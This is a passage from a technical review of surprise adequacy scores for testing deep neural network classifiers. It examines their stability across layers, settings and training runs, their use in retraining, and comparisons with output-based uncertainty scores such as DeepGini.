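A win for the full range therefore means that leaving out the more surprising images did harm, not that selecting by surprise helped. The experiment didn't use surprise to make any set more varied than a random one. If 8,000 of 10,000 attacked images lie in the lower half of the scale, a sample of 100 from the full range will include about 80 from that half. A fairer test of variety would compare 25 images from each quarter of the scale with 100 random images. By the same logic, the MNIST results for BIM-B are among the few in which selecting by surprise beat random selection, and there the useful images were the least surprising ones.

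Another problem is that the accuracy figures cover only attacked images, so a retrained network might have become worse at ordinary ones. The attacked images were also made to fool the original network, so a retrained network that classifies them correctly could still fail if someone ran the same attack on it.

Retraining only indirectly tests the premise that a more varied suite finds more faults in a network. The network misclassified nearly all of these images before retraining, so any 100 of them would reveal a similar number of failures. The experiment therefore can't show whether variety helps a tester find more.

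### The authors' revised answer

Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018 that surprise can guide retraining, but they withdrew most of that claim in 2023. They found no consistent pattern across ranges, attacks and scores, and the effects were small even where sampling from the full range of surprise worked best. One explanation they offer is that a well-trained network has little to gain from any particular choice of extra images, while an undertrained one may benefit from all of them. They cautioned against using surprise alone to guide retraining, and now think it works best for recognising inputs outside the training distribution.

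Retraining changes the network's activations, so a tester who retrains in several rounds has to collect the training traces and calculate the scores again each time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes surprise inefficient when a network changes often. Weiss and Tonella compared surprise with other ways of selecting images for retraining and found it generally inferior to DeepGini, a score based on the output probabilities.

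Kim and colleagues maintain that high surprise is necessary, though not sufficient, for an input to be worth adding to the training set, because high surprise suggests that the input is not already there. Their results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. None of the BIM-B images were in the original MNIST training set, yet those with low surprise under LSA and MDSA improved the network most.

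## How much the scores depend on layer, settings and training run

An input's surprise score depends on the layer the tester chooses, the settings of the calculation, and how much of the training data the input is compared with. It also depends on the training run, because training starts from random weights and the same procedure can produce many different networks. A surprise score is stable if changing any of these four things leaves its results much the same.

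"Results" can mean how a score ranks the inputs or how well it performs a task such as detecting attacked images, and a score can be stable in one sense but not the other. ROC-AUC, which measures detection, changes only when an attacked image and an ordinary one swap places in the ranking, so the order of the ordinary images can change completely without affecting it.

### Choice of layer

Feinman and colleagues expected the last hidden layer to be the best place to look for attacks. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2018 by calculating LSA and DSA from each layer in turn. These are the ROC-AUCs for two of the attacks on MNIST:

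| Layer | LSA, BIM-A | LSA, C&W | DSA, BIM-A | DSA, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 99.94% | 99.48% | 99.85% | 99.39% |
| Second activation layer | 99.46% | 99.23% | 99.39% | 99.69% |
| Pooling layer | 99.73% | 99.61% | 99.32% | 99.69% |
| Last hidden layer | 81.70% | 37.96% | 99.43% | 99.10% |

LSA fails on the C&W images only in the last hidden layer, and DSA hardly changes between layers. LSA may succeed in the early layers because MNIST digits have a plain black background, where even faint changes could cause activations that no training image caused. LSA would then be detecting altered pixels, which are weak evidence of whether the network makes a mistake.

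No layer was best for every attack on CIFAR-10. LSA's ROC-AUC for FGSM fell from 93.31% after the first pooling layer to 63.46% after the third, while its ROC-AUC for BIM-B rose from 78.89% to 99.77%.

DSA can avoid the choice of layer by using all neurons at once. Kim and colleagues' argument that single layers give much more accurate results is only partly true. For BIM-B on CIFAR-10, the best layer reached 90.47% and all neurons together reached 71.66%. But for BIM-A, all neurons together reached 72.93%, more than any of the eleven layers, and for C&W only the two deepest layers did better than all neurons.

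In 2023, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison, adding the MDSA score and two more classifiers. The deepest layer was best in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack, and they found no rule for predicting the best layer. A tester therefore needs examples of what the score should detect, with one set for choosing the layer and another for measuring performance. Reporting results on the same images used to choose the layer makes the score look better than it is.

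The 2018 paper also used different layers for different experiments. On CIFAR-10, the LSA accuracy curves came from the sixth activation layer, the surprise coverage figures from the third, and the retraining results from the fifth. These results describe three different scores, so one can't assume that the LSA that predicted errors is the same LSA that was used in retraining.

### Variance filter and number of neurons

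The variance filter appears to have a dramatic effect in one case. These are the 2023 ROC-AUCs for LSA in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network:

| Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no filter) | 89.86% | 78.89% | 85.43% | 95.74% | 68.88% |
| 120 (default) | 90.15% | 78.30% | 85.93% | 95.77% | 33.64% |
| 111 | 90.13% | 78.48% | 86.21% | 95.78% | 64.45% |
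| 70 | 91.57% | 80.49% | 90.59% | 95.97% | 61.64% |
| 4 | 83.78% | 57.15% | 73.41% | 76.54% | 61.47% |

The drop to 33.64% for C&W with 120 neurons probably means the logistic regression learned the wrong direction. Removing the same eight neurons changed the results for the other four attacks by less than one percentage point, so the scores themselves seem to have barely changed.

Kim and colleagues fitted that regression on about 100 ordinary and 100 attacked images. In a sample of that size, chance alone would rarely push a true ROC-AUC of 66% below 50%. But logistic regression responds to the size of the scores as well as their order, so a few ordinary images with very large LSA could have reversed the fitted relationship. Calculating ROC-AUC directly from the surprise scores avoids this problem, because a value below 50% then always means the attacked images are less surprising.

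The variance filter has smaller, more plausible effects. Its default threshold is $10^{-5}$, but a threshold of $10^{-3}$ gave the highest ROC-AUC in 18 of 30 combinations of network, score and attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For LSA and FGSM on CIFAR-10, the higher threshold removed 57 of 128 neurons and raised the ROC-AUC from 60.65% to 70.58%. For MDSA and C&W on MNIST, the ROC-AUC rose from 85.85% to 90.07%.

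The best variance threshold for one network can be useless for another. A threshold of $10^{-2}$ keeps all 64 neurons of the CIFAR-100 layer and 127 of 128 for SVHN, but only four of 128 for MNIST and none for CIFAR-10. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every variance by 100, so a threshold is hard to interpret without the number of neurons that pass it.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, varied the number of features that LSA uses. They divided 1,000 ordinary test images into 40 random groups of 25. For each of six CIFAR-10 networks, five of them trained to resist attacks, they calculated the rank correlation between a group's surprise and the network's accuracy on it. If surprise indicates errors, the correlation should be strongly negative.

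| Network | LSA, 100 features | LSA, 300 features | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
| Engstrom | 0.83 | 0.63 | −0.82 |
| Carmon | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.88 |
| Rebuffi | 0.91 | −0.84 | −0.85 |
| Gowal70 | −0.83 | −0.86 | −0.89 |
| Gowal28 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.93 |

For the Rebuffi network, changing the number of features turned high LSA from a strong sign of correct predictions into a strong sign of errors. For the Engstrom network, high LSA was a sign of correct predictions instead of errors with both settings. High DSA was a sign of errors, as intended, for all six networks, though on corrupted images its correlations were only between −0.04 and −0.40.

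The size of these correlations is odd. The Rebuffi network classifies about 92% of the images correctly, so a random group of 25 contains about two errors on average. A correlation of 0.91 would mean that these few errors almost entirely determine how the groups rank by LSA. The exact values need confirmation, but the contrast between LSA and DSA is clear.

### Kernel bandwidth

LSA's bandwidth changes what the score measures. Suppose the kernel has the same shape as the covariance of the class and a width factor $h$, and let $d_i$ be the Mahalanobis distance from the new trace to training trace $i$. Apart from a constant,

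$$LSA(x) = -\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d_i^2/2h^2}$$

If $h$ is very small, LSA ranks inputs by the distance to their nearest training trace, much as it does in a large layer. If $h$ is very large, every exponent is close to zero, and LSA is approximately the average of $d_i^2/(2h^2)$. The average of $d_i^2$ equals the squared distance to the class mean plus a constant, so LSA ranks inputs as MDSA does.

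Ranking inputs by distance from the class mean can give a different order from ranking them by distance from the nearest training activation. If a class has only two training activations, −1 and 1, an input with activation 0 is at the mean but 1 unit from the nearest training activation. An input with activation 1.5 is 1.5 units from the mean but only 0.5 units from the nearest training activation.

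| Kernel width | LSA of the input at 0 | LSA of the input at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.27 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.18 |

With the narrow kernel, the input at 0 is the more surprising, and with the wide one it is the less surprising.

Weiss and colleagues trained 100 MNIST networks separately and tested how well LSA detected adversarial images on each, using several bandwidths. ROC-AUCs varied much more across the networks at some bandwidths than at others. Scott's rule (the default) and Silverman's rule (a similar formula) both gave good results with little spread, so a tester who sets the bandwidth by hand has more to justify than one who keeps the default.

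### Comparing with part of the training data

Testers often want to save time by using only some of the training traces. Kim and colleagues calculated surprise from random samples and measured the rank correlation with the scores from the full training set, averaged over 20 samples:

| Network | LSA, 10% | DSA, 10% | MDSA, 10% | LSA, 30% | DSA, 30% | MDSA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
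| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | failed | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | failed | – | 0.75 | 0.92 | – | 0.96 |
| Dave-2 | 0.92 | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |
| Chauffeur | 0.97 | – | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | 1.00 |

Kim and colleagues state in the caption to their main table, which leaves out ImageNet, that the correlation is above 0.80 in all cases, so 10% of the training data is enough. Their own figures for CIFAR-100 contradict this, and ImageNet also fell short of 0.80.

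A 10% sample of either dataset leaves few traces per class. On the other networks, MDSA lost almost nothing from sampling, because it needs only enough traces to estimate a mean and a covariance matrix well.

DSA loses accuracy because each score depends on one particular reference point, and a 10% sample leaves out 90% of the reference points. Even with 70% of the traces, DSA's correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.94.

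Detection can still work well despite these changes in rank, as it did for DSA when Weiss and colleagues kept a third of the MNIST traces. LSA was somewhat more sensitive to sampling but still worked well with half of the traces. On corrupted images, random sampling worked slightly better for DSA than the two more elaborate methods. A tester who wants to separate altered images from ordinary ones can therefore discard a large share of the traces on a dataset like MNIST, but one who wants to rank ordinary images for labelling should first check the rank correlation.

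Sampling is most valuable on large datasets. On ImageNet, a 10% sample cut the time for MDSA from more than four hours to 27 minutes but also changed the ranking considerably. *Exploring ML testing in practice* reports that scale was one reason Axis Communications chose another metric, and that the company encouraged research on calculating surprise from representative subsets.

### One hundred training runs

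Training the same network twice usually produces different weights, even if the accuracy is nearly the same. To find out how much this affects the scores, Weiss and colleagues trained their 100 MNIST networks with the same architecture. Each network had two convolutional layers with pooling, a dropout layer (which switches off random neurons during training) and two dense layers.

They scored the 10,000 ordinary test images and two altered versions of the test set. FGSM produced the adversarial version. The corrupted version had realistic damage, such as changed contrast or added elements. For each network, they measured how well LSA and DSA separated altered images from ordinary ones:

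| Score and images | Mean ROC-AUC | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, adversarial | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.046 (as printed) | 0.988 |
| LSA, adversarial | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| DSA, corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| LSA, corrupted | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.758 | 0.795 |

The lowest value for DSA on adversarial images, printed as 0.046, must be a misprint, because a single network scoring that low would push the standard deviation above 0.09. The printed range of 0.023 implies a minimum of 0.965, but the true minimum may be 0.946, which differs from the printed value by one digit. In that case the printed range is also wrong and should be 0.042, which is about five standard deviations, as in the other three rows.

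Weiss and colleagues reproduced part of the 2018 results. Both scores detected FGSM images well on average, with means close to the 98.45% for DSA and 93.29% for LSA that Kim and colleagues had found in the last hidden layer. Weiss and colleagues used a different network and their own faster software, so the finding doesn't depend on the original code. They did not repeat the other four attacks, the CIFAR-10 experiments or the retraining. They added a test on corrupted images, which both scores detected less well.

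The experiment also showed that LSA's success at detecting adversarial images depends on the training run. Its ROC-AUC was 0.88 in one network and 0.96 in another. If the results are roughly Gaussian, two runs will differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time. A researcher who trains one network and finds that a new method beats LSA by 0.02 may just have trained a network on which LSA happens to do poorly.

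This dependence matters because many researchers use surprise to evaluate other techniques. Weiss and colleagues found 15 papers that had used it in experiments by January 2021. Seven compared a new technique with it, and four used it to validate existing techniques because they had no ground truth.

Although the scores are fragile, even the lowest believable figure for detection, 0.758, is far above chance. For a fixed network, layer, setting and set of training traces, LSA and DSA each give an image the same score every time. The order of the two scores was also stable on corrupted images, where DSA's worst run beat LSA's best.

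The results do not show whether different networks give high surprise scores to the same images. Two networks could have the same ROC-AUC but give their highest scores to different ordinary images. For a tester choosing images to label, this agreement matters more than ROC-AUC, and rank correlations between the 100 networks' scores would have measured it.

Some of the spread on adversarial images may also come from the attack. FGSM tailors its changes to a particular network, so the attacks on some networks may have been easier to detect. The corrupted images aren't tailored to a network, and their standard deviations were at most about half as large.

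MNIST is small and clean, and Weiss and colleagues point out that one dataset can't show how common the instability is or whether LSA is always worse affected. The two papers by Kim and colleagues allow a rough comparison on a second dataset, CIFAR-10. In the sixth activation layer of their networks, LSA's ROC-AUC for C&W images was 60.40% in 2018 and 50.26% in 2023, while DSA's was 85.42% and 79.88%. However, they fitted the detector on fewer images in 2023, and the networks may have differed in more than their starting weights, because both papers describe a 12-layer convolutional network but one lists 2,208 neurons and the other 7,796.

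Repeating an experiment doesn't capture variation between training runs unless the researcher also trains the network again from scratch. Kim and colleagues ran each retraining experiment 20 times, but every run started from the same trained network. Their averages therefore reflect random variation in the choice of 100 images and in retraining, but not in the original training run.

Weiss and colleagues recommend calculating LSA on several independently trained networks and taking the mean. This makes more sense for a researcher evaluating LSA as a method than for a tester with one network to deploy, because an image with high LSA on nine other networks may have low LSA on that one. The range of LSA values can also differ between networks, in which case the network with the largest range would dominate the mean. Averaging ranks instead of LSA values avoids this.

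*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers all three surprise scores on 17 models fine-tuned for tasks on program code, such as finding vulnerabilities. Only some of the findings from image classifiers held for these models, and results varied substantially between tasks and models. The study uses published models without retraining any of them, so it can't separate differences between training runs from differences between models.

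*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting tests, including LSA and DSA, on 13 models for images, text and Android apps. When the number of selected inputs changed, the methods' performance in finding faults and estimating accuracy stayed largely stable, but their performance in guiding retraining fluctuated considerably. These results concern stability across labelling budgets, not the stability of the scores themselves. The 2021 MNIST experiment remains the most direct evidence on how scores vary between training runs.

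### Practices that would have caught the problems

Ghamizi and colleagues listed ten hazards in experiments on testing neural networks and checked 30 papers from leading software engineering venues for them. Several of their recommendations, if followed, would have exposed the problems with surprise scores.

They advise researchers to tune the settings of both the network and the testing method. Trying several variance filters, feature counts and bandwidths would have shown how much LSA depends on them. Twelve of the 30 papers either didn't tune the network settings or didn't mention doing so, and none met the highest standard for tuning them.

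They also recommend evaluating on current networks. Seven of the papers used only networks that were already out of date at the time. LSA looks like a good indicator of errors on ordinary images when only the Standard network is tested, but not when the Engstrom network is added.

Another recommendation is to use the strongest available attacks, since FGSM is weak, but none of the 30 papers did. Evaluating on several attacks would also have revealed the effect of the layer, as LSA on CIFAR-10 shows.

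The advice from Ghamizi and colleagues would not have caught the differences between training runs. They argue that repeating experiments is of little use because training already involves repetition over many batches and epochs. They ran their own experiments five times and found a standard deviation of less than 1%. But their networks were already trained, so these repeats couldn't show what a new training run would change. A standard deviation just below 1% would also not be negligible, since LSA's standard deviation on adversarial images was 1.4 percentage points. The ten hazards also don't include calculating a score from too small a sample of the training data.

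### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate a score from its description. For LSA on the MNIST network of 2023, the description would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer | Last hidden layer, 128 neurons |
| Neurons used | 120, after a variance threshold of $10^{-5}$ |
| Training traces | All 50,000, grouped by predicted class |
| Density estimate | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth by Scott's rule |
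| Software | The authors' published code, with Keras 2.3.1 |
| Inputs | 10,000 ordinary test images and the attacked images, with the settings of each attack |
| Trained networks | One |

For a convolutional layer, the report also has to explain how the tester turned its output into a vector. The layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, so a trace can contain the output at every position or one average per filter. For DSA, the tester should give the formula, since published versions differ. For MDSA, the tester should give the number of traces in the smallest class, so that readers can judge whether the covariance matrices are reliable.

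Software that replaces a failed estimate with a fixed value can hide the failure, so testers should report how many estimates failed and any constant that the program adds to the variances. A tester who samples the training data should state the sampling method, the random seed and the number of traces left per class, and ideally the rank correlation with the full data on at least one network.

Claims about a method should report the mean and standard deviation over several training runs. If LSA's ROC-AUC on adversarial images varies between runs as much as it did on MNIST, the standard error of the mean is about 0.006 with five networks and about 0.003 with 20. Claims about a single deployed network don't need other runs, but the tester should publish or archive that network's weights, because training a new network won't reproduce its scores.

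## Whether activation novelty adds anything to prediction uncertainty

A network's class probabilities already measure its uncertainty with little computation. A surprise score, even a stable one, is therefore worth calculating only if it finds errors that those probabilities would miss.

### Scores calculated from the output

Let $p_1, \ldots, p_C$ be the class probabilities, with $p_{(1)}$ the largest and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Four common uncertainty scores use only these numbers. The last three columns apply them to three sets of probabilities:

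| Score | Formula | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One minus the gap between the top two | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

The gap score ranks the even split between two classes as the most uncertain prediction, while DeepGini and entropy rank the spread over three classes as the most uncertain. With only two classes, all the scores rank predictions in the same order, because each score rises as the top probability falls.

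Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini in 2020 as a score for deciding which test inputs to label first. It equals the probability that two labels drawn independently from the network's class probabilities would differ. They valued it partly because it reaches its maximum only when all classes are equally likely, but Weiss and Tonella point out that one minus the top probability has the same property.

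Monte Carlo dropout, like Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure, runs the network repeatedly on the same input and switches off random neurons each time, so the predictions can differ. Weiss and Tonella used 200 runs per input and scored each input by the share of runs that disagreed with the most common prediction. If 150 of the 200 runs predict "7", the score is 0.25.

If a network's probabilities were correct for every input, one minus the top probability would be the exact chance of an error, and no other score could rank the inputs better. Activation novelty can therefore help only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that is related to novelty, for example if the network is too confident about unfamiliar inputs.

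### The same output from different traces

Novelty and uncertainty are different properties, as a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer can show. Suppose the final scores of its two classes are $h_1$ and $-h_1$, where $h_1$ is the first neuron's activation, so that the output ignores the second neuron. The training traces of the first class have a mean of (1.5, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each neuron, without correlation. The network predicts this class for four new inputs:

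| Trace | One minus the top probability | MDSA |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| (3, 10) | 0.002 | 10.1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| (30, 0) | practically 0 | 28.5 |

The network assigns identical probabilities to the first two inputs, but the second is far more novel. It assigns nearly even probabilities to the third, although that input's trace is slightly less novel than the first's.

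The same thing can happen in larger networks. If the final layer calculates its scores from a trace $h$ as $Wh + b$, adding a vector $v$ to the trace changes the scores by $Wv$. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same whenever all the entries of $Wv$ are equal. With $C$ classes, this imposes at most $C - 1$ independent conditions on $v$. If the trace comes from a layer of $d$ neurons, at least $d - C + 1$ independent directions leave the probabilities unchanged. With 128 neurons and ten classes, at least 119 directions do so.

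Two traces in the last hidden layer can give the same probabilities only if they differ in these directions and no others. A network with 64 neurons in that layer and 100 classes may have no such directions. Its probabilities would then determine the trace, and any surprise score from that layer would, in principle, be a function of the output.

In practice, uncertainty scores can also miss novelty in directions that the output does use. The fourth input in the table is 28.5 standard deviations from the mean, but its top probability is so close to 1 that a tester could not distinguish it from an ordinary confident prediction. Moving further in this direction increases the network's confidence even as the trace becomes less familiar.

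This doesn't show that more novel inputs are more often misclassified. Novelty in an ignored direction can't change the prediction, so it can only indicate that the input is unusual in some way. A photograph of a shoe might produce the trace (3, 10), but so might a correctly classified digit on tinted paper. Only experiments can show whether such traces are associated with errors.

### The 2022 comparison

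Weiss and Tonella ran the most thorough experiment on this question, which replicated and extended the study that introduced DeepGini. They compared 39 ways of ordering test inputs: 24 based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise, and five on uncertainty, including DeepGini. The tasks were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and IMDB (film reviews classified as positive or negative). They trained 100 networks for each task, which limits the effect of variation in surprise scores between training runs.

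Each network processed an ordinary test set and a second set that added corrupted inputs. The original DeepGini study had added adversarial examples, but Weiss and Tonella considered this unfair to surprise and neuron coverage. Many attacks stop changing an image once a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one. The correct class still has a high probability, so any score based on the output will flag the image as uncertain. Adversarial images are also unrealistic, because the attacker designs them around the network's internal calculations.

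They used existing corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made their own corrupted inputs for the other two tasks. They blurred, flipped and added noise to the pictures of clothing. To the film reviews, they added typos, ill-chosen synonyms and wrong words that a phone's autocorrect might insert.

The table gives the APFD of the main methods. The last row is the highest possible APFD, estimated from the accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report.

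| Method | MNIST | MNIST, corrupted | Fashion | Fashion, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | IMDB | IMDB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.5% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 71.5% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| MDSA | 89.9% | 68.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 53.0% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| LSA | 87.5% | 65.1% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 68.9% |
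| One minus the top probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4% | 90.6% | 83.7% | 73.1% | – | – | 60.4% | 56.6% |
| Highest possible | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 82.4% | 91.9% | 90.1% |

On all eight test sets, DSA was the best surprise score, but DeepGini beat it. The difference ranged from less than one percentage point on corrupted Fashion-MNIST to 18 on corrupted MNIST. On CIFAR-10, LSA was no better than a random order.

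The APFD figures understate the difference between the methods because the model misclassifies so many CIFAR-10 images. Converted to ROC-AUC, the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 are about 0.80 for DeepGini and 0.66 for DSA. DSA does find errors, but far less reliably than DeepGini, which uses the model's output probabilities.

The surprise scores were also much slower than DeepGini. DeepGini ordered an MNIST test set in less than two seconds, while MDSA, the fastest surprise score, took one minute, LSA two and a half minutes, and DSA almost 18 minutes. The DSA and LSA times are longer than those in Weiss's earlier MNIST experiments, but the traces here had 1,600 activations.

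Weiss and Tonella tested all 741 pairs of methods for significant differences. DeepGini, entropy and one minus the top probability beat the best surprise and neuron coverage methods, with large effsizes, but did not differ significantly from each other. For the film reviews, DeepGini, entropy, the gap score and one minus the top probability had exactly the same APFD, because all four rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes.

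Surprise compares less favourably with prediction uncertainty on corrupted inputs than on ordinary ones. On MNIST, adding corrupted images cut DSA's APFD by 23 points and DeepGini's by only ten, even though corruption makes inputs unfamiliar and so should favour a novelty score. This may be because many corrupted digits are unfamiliar but still easy to classify, so DSA ranks them ahead of ordinary digits that the network gets wrong. Weiss and Tonella didn't test this explanation.

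In the same experiment, counting the neurons whose activations exceeded their training maximum gave 70.4% on corrupted MNIST, slightly more than DSA. Most other neuron coverage methods were close to random or worse. Ranking inputs directly by surprise tended to work better than ranking them by how many new intervals of surprise they covered.

The study covers four fairly small tasks, and Weiss and Tonella caution against applying its conclusions to other uses of the scores. In particular, a score that ranks errors well may still estimate the chance of an error poorly. They note that one minus the top probability tends to underestimate that chance.

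### Choosing inputs for retraining

Surprise did better for choosing training data. A network may be likely to misclassify an ambiguous digit that resembles many training examples, but it may learn little from that digit, while an unfamiliar digit might fill a gap in the training set.

Weiss and Tonella split each test set into two parts. Each method chose inputs from one part, and they added these to the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other part. They also retrained on randomly chosen inputs, a comparison that Kim and colleagues' retraining experiments lacked. For the test sets with corrupted inputs, the results were as follows, with each method's gain over random selection in percentage points:

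| | MNIST | Fashion | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 93.68% | 72.17% | 64.74% | 80.28% |
| Accuracy with random selection | 95.52% | 75.20% | 65.66% | 81.45% |
| DSA | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| MDSA | +0.04 | +0.64 | +0.36 | +0.47 |
| LSA | +0.11 | +0.78 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| One minus the top probability | +0.90 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
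| Monte Carlo dropout | +1.22 | +1.53 | – | +0.35 |

DSA did not differ significantly from the simple uncertainty scores, and the estimated differences were small. On the corrupted film reviews, DSA and MDSA performed slightly better. Weiss and Tonella suggest that the different kind of data or corruption could explain this.

DSA's lead over DeepGini is only about a tenth of a percentage point, and most of the improvement came from retraining itself. On MNIST, for example, retraining on randomly selected images raised accuracy by 1.84 points, and selecting them by DSA added another 0.80. With ordinary test sets, no method beat random selection by more than 0.3 points. DSA is a reasonable way to choose retraining data, but these results give no reason to prefer it to DeepGini, which takes two seconds to compute.

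### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The uncertainty scores' advantage is smaller in a newer comparison with larger networks. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ordered the test inputs of 14 image and text classifiers and scored each ordering with a measure called RAUC. RAUC adds up the number of errors found so far at each point in the ordering, then divides the sum by the sum for a perfect ordering. A perfect ordering therefore scores 1, whatever the error rate.

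Over the whole test set, DSA beat DeepGini on six of the 14 networks, but never by more than 0.004. On the other eight it trailed by up to 0.030. LSA did worse than DeepGini on all 14. The start of the ordering matters more to a tester with a limited budget, and DeepGini beat DSA on every network over the first 500 inputs. The difference ranged from 0.001 on one CIFAR-10 network to 0.085 on one CIFAR-100 network.

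DSA was therefore behind at the start of the list but slightly ahead overall on six networks, so it must have caught up further down. DeepGini places the errors that a network makes with confidence far down the list. DSA may be better at finding these errors, but differences of a few thousandths are too small to establish that.

Liu and colleagues also tested six networks on adversarial images from four attacks. DSA and DeepGini performed almost equally, with average RAUCs of 0.898 and 0.895 over the whole set. These results don't show the advantage that Weiss and Tonella worried adversarial images would give DeepGini. Their argument concerned attacks that stop once the wrong class scores slightly higher than the right one, while three of these four attacks can push an image well past that point.

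#### A result in the opposite direction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, report that surprise clearly outperformed prediction uncertainty at finding errors. They used each method to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs and counted the misclassified ones. Averaged over these sizes and 22 combinations of classifier and test set, DSA found 105 errors in 125 inputs, compared with 59 for both DeepGini and entropy. DSA was in the best statistical group in 21 of the 22 combinations, and the type of distribution shift made little difference. They recommend DSA for finding errors in classifiers.

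These figures are surprisingly high for the tasks with two classes. The networks classified about 85% to 88% of all the ordinary film reviews correctly, but they misclassified between 116 and 124 of every 125 reviews that DSA selected, depending on the network. A network that classified a set of Android apps from 2019 as malware or harmless with 96% accuracy misclassified every app that DSA selected.

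If a two-class network gets every input in a group wrong, reversing its predictions for that group makes them all correct. A tester could then use DSA to improve the network without labelling anything. This is not impossible, but it would be a remarkable finding in its own right.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to its ability to find inputs close to a class boundary, but that can't explain an error rate of more than 90%. The network should misclassify about half of the inputs that lie right on the boundary between two classes. DeepGini's results fit this, with 60 to 69 errors per 125 film reviews.

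Liu and colleagues also tested DeepGini and DSA on the film reviews. Both reached a RAUC of about 0.5 over the first 500 reviews, so roughly half of the reviews ranked near the top were errors. The two studies' results match for DeepGini but not for DSA.

A program would produce such results if it compared each input with the training traces of its true class instead of its predicted class. A misclassified input usually lies far from its true class, so its score would be high, but the tester would have to label every input first, which is the work the method is supposed to reduce. The figures don't prove that this happened. On ordinary MNIST they look much less extreme, with 45 to 79 errors for DSA and 51 to 69 for DeepGini, which is evidence against a mistake affecting every dataset. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check which class the program uses before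 relying on the result.

DSA came last in their retraining experiment. Retraining on the inputs it selected lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.28 percentage points on average, while retraining on DeepGini's selections raised it by 3.59. Accuracy fell most on the 2019 Android set, by 28 points. Zhang and colleagues had found that Android networks did better when retrained on the selected inputs alone. A network retrained only on inputs it previously misclassified may learn to reverse its predictions, which would explain the 28-point drop.

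DSA's errors were also no more varied than DeepGini's, relative to the number each method found. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. DSA's errors fell into ten clusters on average and DeepGini's into seven, but DSA also found more errors per cluster, about ten compared with between eight and nine for DeepGini.

#### Fine-tuned networks

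*MetaSel* examines networks adapted to new conditions by further training on a small amount of new data. It fine-tunes image classifiers on corrupted images and compares its own method with ten others, including the surprise scores LSA, DSA and MDSA. For medium levels of corruption, it lists the best of those ten for each of 92 combinations of network and labelling budget. None of the three surprise scores was the best in any combination.

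The simple output scores were the best of the ten in only six combinations, so a tester can do better than the output of a single network. The method that was best most often, in 43 combinations, adds a count of how many separately trained networks disagree with the prediction. Nearest Neighbor Smoothing, which averages an input's class probabilities with those of similar test inputs, was best in 15.

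DATIS, which performed best in 27 combinations, is more like a surprise measure because it finds the nearest training traces. It weights each of these neighbours by $e^{-d^2/\tau}$, where $d$ is its distance from the new trace and $\tau$ is a chosen constant, and sums the weights for each class. The score is the largest total among the other classes divided by the total for the predicted class.

But DATIS measures disagreement between the neighbours' classes and the prediction, as the trust score does, rather than novelty. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and the nearest traces are one of the predicted class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2. The score is $e^{-2}/e^{-1}$, or 0.37. It would still be 0.37 if the squared distances were 101 and 102, although the input would then be far from all training data. The success of DATIS suggests that hidden activations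 contain useful information about errors, but that distance from the training data may be the wrong thing to extract.

### Errors the network makes with confidence

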